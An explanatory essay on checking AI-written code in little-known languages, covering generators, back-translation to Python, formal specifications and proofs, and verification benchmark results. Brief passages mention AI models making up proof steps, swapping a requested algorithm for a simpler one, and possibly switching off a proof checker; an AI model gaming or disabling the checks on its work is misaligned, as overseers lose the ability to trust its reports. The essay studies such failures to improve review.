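The simplest option is to ask the model for Python or Java in the first place. Models usually make fewer mistakes in these languages than in Racket, and far more people can review the result.

A strictly typed language such as Rust also turns some silent errors into compile errors. In Lua, the online shop's condition "if stock" is true even when the stock is zero. Rust requires a condition to be a true-or-false value, so the compiler rejects a number there. But many wrong programs still compile, as the Haskell results showed.

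Some systems apply type rules even earlier, by preventing the model from writing anything that would break them. *Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (Du, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes this as an effective way to reduce compile errors, but adds that finding deeper errors requires tools that analyse what a program does as well as its form.

Many organisations can't choose the language freely. A factory controller runs only the languages its maker supports, and a bank with millions of lines of COBOL would have to translate them to switch languages, which can introduce new faults. Python is also usually much slower than Rust or C, which makes little difference to an overnight report but could rule it out for a program that has to respond within milliseconds. The most widely read language may also not suit the reviewers. An automation engineer, for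 example, may find a ladder diagram easier to check than the same logic in Python.

Choosing popular languages for safety could also harm less popular ones. If fewer people write Racket, newer models will have less Racket to learn from, giving people another reason to avoid it. AI support already influences some developers' choice of tools. LeadDev's *The programming languages facing an AI-driven existential crisis* (2025) quotes Nick Blow, the technology chief of an education company, who switched web frameworks partly because AI tools handled the new one better. Another developer said that AI should make niche languages easier to use but was in practice pushing people towards popular ones.

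It's less clear how strongly models themselves steer people towards Python. In Moumoula and colleagues' study, models that answered in the wrong language often switched to Python, which suggests some bias towards it. But a technology officer at GitLab told LeadDev that AI had recommended Rust for recent projects without being asked. An organisation can test its own model by giving it a few dozen requests that don't name a language and counting how often it chooses each one.

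### Reviewing the generator

When a program has to be in a language that hardly anyone reads, the model can write a Python program that generates it. The best agents did this for Brainfuck. The generator gives names to Brainfuck's memory cells, which a reviewer could use, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether people find more faults by reading the generator than by reading its output.

The reviewer still has to trust the parts of the generator that contain the other language. Suppose a Python generator writes Lua code for the online shop and includes this function:

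```
def when_in_stock(count, action):
    return f"if {count} then {action} end"
```

A Python programmer can follow this function, and its name describes what it should do. But the text in quotation marks is Lua, which treats 0 as true, so the generated shop will sell items that have run out. Adding "> 0" after the count would fix this. Someone fluent in Lua would have to check this function, but only once, even if the generator uses it in a hundred programs. Generators therefore work best when all the text in the other language is in a small set of functions that rarely change.

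The reviewer also needs to know that the generator produced the program in use. Another person can check this by running the generator again and comparing its output with that program character by character. If someone has edited the output by hand, the review of the generator no longer covers it.

LLMLift, a system that Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs*, built for moving existing programs into specialised languages, reduces how much people have to trust. It works in four steps:

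1. People write a short Python definition of each operation in the specialised language.
2. A language model rewrites the existing program in Python, using only those operations.
3. An automatic prover checks that the rewritten program gives the same result as the original for every input.
4. Fixed rules convert the Python into the specialised language.

One of their examples is a Java program that adds up the numbers below 100 in a list. The model's version replaces every number that is 100 or more with 0 and adds up the results. The rules turn this version into code for Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data.

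The prover catches the model's mistakes but not mistakes in the definitions. In the Java example, the Python definition of Spark's "reduce" operation returns 0 for an empty list, as the Java program does, but Spark's real operation stops with an error. The proof is valid, yet the final program fails on an empty list where the original returns 0. That failure would be visible when it happened, but a wrong definition could also produce wrong results without an error. Someone who knows Spark therefore needs to check the definitions and the conversion rules.

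### Translating the code back into Python

If the code already exists, a model can translate it into Python for people to read. The original program doesn't have to change, so this suits old systems. But the translator may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the code.

The shop's Lua program contains this line:

```
if stock then accept_order() end
```

A translator that follows Python's rules would write:

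```
if stock: accept_order()
```

A Python programmer would correctly conclude that this version refuses orders when the stock is zero, and would approve it. The fault is no longer visible, because the translator has accidentally repaired it. A faithful translation would look stranger:

```
if stock is not None and stock is not False: accept_order()
```

This version accepts orders at zero stock, as the Lua program does, and its odd condition might prompt the reviewer to ask why.

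Running both programs on the same inputs reveals the bad translation. With a stock of zero, the Lua program accepts the order and the Python program rejects it.

Running the programs can't replace reading the translation, though. If the request was for a 10 percent discount but the model wrote code for 20 percent, a faithful translation would contain the same mistake, and the programs' outputs would match. The table shows what happens in each case.

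| Fault in the Lua program | What the translator does | Fault visible in the Python text? | Programs disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts orders at zero stock | Follows Lua's rule | Yes | No |
| Accepts orders at zero stock | Follows Python's rule | No | Yes |
| Gives the wrong discount | Copies the discount | Yes | No |
| Gives the wrong discount | Changes it to match the request | No | Yes |

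In every row, either reading the translation or running the programs can expose the fault. The fault goes undetected if the reader overlooks it in a faithful translation, or if the inputs don't include a case where the programs differ.

The choice of inputs therefore matters. If two programs differ on a share p of possible inputs, the chance that N random inputs reveal the difference is

1 − (1 − p)^N

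If the shop's stock can be any whole number from 0 to 999, only one of the thousand possible values, zero, reveals the fault. A thousand random tests would have a 63 percent chance of finding it, and five thousand would have a 99 percent chance. One deliberate test at zero would find it. Testers should therefore include zero, empty lists, missing values and the largest allowed numbers. For a factory controller, they would also need to compare the outputs after every scan.

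The last row of the table is a reason not to show the translator the original request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on formal specifications, which are written in a language that a machine can check. One model translated each specification into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compared the translation with that requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first item from a list, but the translation described removing the last item, which exposed the mistake in the specification.

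Letting the translator see the requirement lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 3 percentage points, depending on the formal language. This average gives equal weight to accuracy on correct specifications and accuracy on faulty ones. Translation helped more by reducing false alarms than by catching faults. In one language, the two-step method caught slightly more faulty specifications than a single model that saw everything and had the same advice, but in another it caught 88 percent while the single model caught 96 percent. In a version where the second model also saw the specification, the benefit almost disappeared with the strongest model. Hiding the requirement is easy, but it seems to matter less as models improve.

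A translator that applies fixed rules is less likely to guess what the author meant. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such a tool to translate Rust programs into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They ran 105 of the programs in both languages on 19,555 test cases, and the results matched every time. But each language needs its own translator, and few people have a reason to build one for a company's in-house language.

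### A small specification and its proof

A specification lets people check what a program must do without reading how it does it. Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their specifications, the specification could be:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
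```

The "requires" line limits the specification to lists with at least one number. The first "ensures" line means that the result must be in the list, and the second means that no number in the list may be larger than the result. For the list 5, 3, 7, only 7 meets both conditions. A program could return 8 without the first "ensures" line, or 5 without the second.

A model can then write the program, which might go through the list while storing the largest number so far. To prove that this works, the model adds a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and after every step. Here, the invariant is that the stored number is one of those already read and that none of them is larger. By the end of the list, the program has read every number, so the result meets the specification. Dafny's verifier checks this reasoning for every possible list, whereas a test checks only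 one list at a time.

Similar tools exist for widely used languages. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) lists Verus for Rust and Nagini for Python. In Lean, the author instead builds the proof step by step, and a small program called the kernel checks the result.

A model's unfamiliarity with a proof language does much less harm than its unfamiliarity with Lua. The checker rejects an invalid Lean proof, so a model that is bad at proofs mostly wastes time and money. People still have to trust the checker and confirm that the model hasn't switched it off. Dafny and Lean both let an author assume something without proving it, so a careful system rejects any program that uses such an assumption.

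### How often models can prove their programs correct

Researchers call this approach vericoding: generating a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models, usually giving each one five attempts per task and showing it the checker's error messages after each failure. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean.

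The tasks differed between languages, so *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. A solution counted only if it passed the checker and another model agreed that it used the requested algorithm. Success was again highest in Dafny. In Verus, models often failed to write valid code, while in Lean they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes made steps up.

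Later studies report much higher success on the narrower task of proving existing programs correct. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Dafny. Serbanuta and colleagues tested their own verifier by using Claude Opus 5.5 on 1,007 short Rust programs. The model proved every program correct in Lean, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

| Study and model | Task | Dafny (%) | Verus (%) | Lean (%) |
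|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, best model in each language | write program and proof | 67.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | write program and proof, matched tasks | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | write program and proof, matched tasks | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Breen and colleagues, AxDafny | prove existing programs | 92.7 | not tested | not tested |
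| Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | prove existing programs | not tested | 98 | 100 |

The Verus score in the last row comes from only 50 problems, the ones with the longest published proofs. The model may have seen those proofs in training, whereas the Lean proofs were new. Five months earlier, the best model in *VeriContest* (2026), the benchmark that supplied these programs, had proved about 14 percent of them in Verus. That model had a single attempt, while the agents working in Lean could read the errors and try again up to 40 times. Even so, finding the proof no longer seems to be the main obstacle for short programs.

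Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 software projects in Lean. GPT-5.5 fully verified 27 of them, and ten others were too hard for every agent in the study. Newer models may do better. In a few cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specification. The programs were correct, but a company that needed the original speed would have had to specify it.

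### When a proved program is still wrong

A proof is only as useful as the specification, and sometimes the specification is nearly empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published method that writes programs in Dafny before converting them to Python. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one set of problems. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no conditions on the result, so the verifier had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. In the researchers' own system, which requires a specification for every part of a program, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

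A specification can also look complete but be too weak. Amster and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires a sorting program to return its output in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to check 161 Lean specifications that people had written for another benchmark. They found 80 that were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. In 13 other cases, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning, and the specification captured only one.

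Asking a model to write the specification doesn't solve the problem. The best model in *VeriContest* wrote a correct program for 97.5 percent of the English descriptions but a correct specification for only 57 percent. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote many more valid specifications than the other two models tested, but only slightly more that matched the requirement. A team that relies on a model-written specification instead of reading the code may therefore be relying on the model's weaker skill.

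Specification languages can also cause semantic carry-over. In Lean, subtracting 50 from 30 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which can't be negative. Suppose a specification uses natural numbers and defines an account's balance as deposits minus withdrawals. If a customer deposits $30 and withdraws $50, a Python programmer would expect a balance of −$20. In Lean the balance is zero, so a program that erases the $20 debt meets the specification.

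People who can't read Lean can help test a specification by supplying right and wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good specification for finding the largest number accepts 7 and rejects 5 and 8. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a way to look for weak specifications by making small changes that mimic programming errors in a program. If the changed program returns the smallest number and still passes the verifier, the specification is too weak.

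Another option is to write the specification as examples in ordinary English that a computer can run as tests. Zietsman describes a list of ten items shown five to a page, where a request for page 1 must return items 6 to 10. A manager who expected page 1 to show the first five items would notice that the program counts pages from zero. Each example covers only one case, and someone has to write the code that connects the English to the program. But for an office with no programmers, a few dozen examples may be more useful than a proof that nobody there can interpret.

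### What people had to read in the AI-written proofs of 2026

In mathematics, people can know that a proof's conclusion follows without reading every step if Lean has checked it. In September 2026, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". According to Quanta Magazine, Lean's check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof.

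They did have to know what the conclusion was. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that Lean can check a proof of a statement but not whether the statement is the one its author meant. For the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, it matters a great deal whether the statement allows an outside force to act on the fluid.

Months before OpenAI's proof, Skrivan argued on a forum for Lean users that a public Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026). The file was separate from OpenAI's proof, and Skrivan remembered it as mostly AI-generated. One objection was that the file defined a quantity called T as a real number. If T is the time at which a solution ends, the definition can't describe a solution that lasts forever, which the original problem asks about. A person would need to know both Lean and the mathematics to notice this.

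The Lean community has responded by checking statements separately from proofs. In a discussion on the same forum, Rute (2025) called for clear target statements that people can check, kept apart from the proofs. Lean's public leaderboard now has a similar split, in which people review each new problem before it joins the benchmark and a program checks the submitted solutions.

A company could do the same with its software, but it would have fewer people to rely on. A payroll specification may have only one reader and use new definitions, whereas a famous theorem attracts many expert readers and uses definitions that mathematicians have tested for years.

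Even a short statement can require a lot of reading. One program that Serbanuta and colleagues verified reverses the digits of a number. The Lean theorem about it fits on one line, but it only states that a function called reverse_main_spec returns a result. To understand what that means, a person has to read about 25 lines of definitions. The definitions are in ordinary Rust, which many more people can read than Lean. However, they build the reversed number one digit at a time, much as the program does, so someone who misunderstood the task could make the same mistake in both.

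### What an organisation can require now

Organisations can set rules for generated code before better tools are available. They could start by measuring error rates separately for each language, using the same model and tools as their staff. The test should count programs that fail to run separately from those that run but give wrong results. It should also include enough tasks to give a reliable estimate, because a model that makes no mistakes on 50 Lua tasks could still have a true error rate of almost 6 percent. Organisations should repeat the test when they change models.

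They could also require a qualified reader for any code that could cause serious harm, as functional-safety standards in effect already do. This reader should be able to find faults planted in code written in the niche language, including some that would be correct in Python. The reader could review a generator or a specification instead of the code, but someone fluent in the niche language would still have to check the parts that depend on it.

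The most important rule is not to release a program that has neither a qualified reader nor an independent check. A check is independent if its expected results come from somewhere other than the model that wrote the program, such as an employee's calculation, a trusted older system or a specification that a competent person has read. A second AI reviewer wouldn't count on its own, because it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

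How much checking is enough depends on what could go wrong. An organisation might begin with rules like these:

| If the program is wrong | Example | Minimum before release |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has to redo some work | chart for an internal meeting | one result worked out by hand |
| People lose money or records are wrong, but staff can correct them | payroll deductions | tests with answers from payroll staff, and a fluent reader for a sample of the code |
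| Someone could be hurt, or the damage is permanent | valve on a chemical tank | a fluent reader for all of the code, and an independent check such as a simulation that includes equipment faults |

These minimums are judgements, and an organisation should adjust them as it learns which faults get through. Someone other than the person who wants to release the program should decide which row applies, since there will be pressure to choose the first row.

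The rules would slow some projects down, especially in small teams. But a team without anyone who can read Racket has other choices. It can ask for the program in Python, pay an expert for a few hours or work out some of the answers itself. If none of those is possible for a program that controls a valve, the team shouldn't connect the program to the valve.
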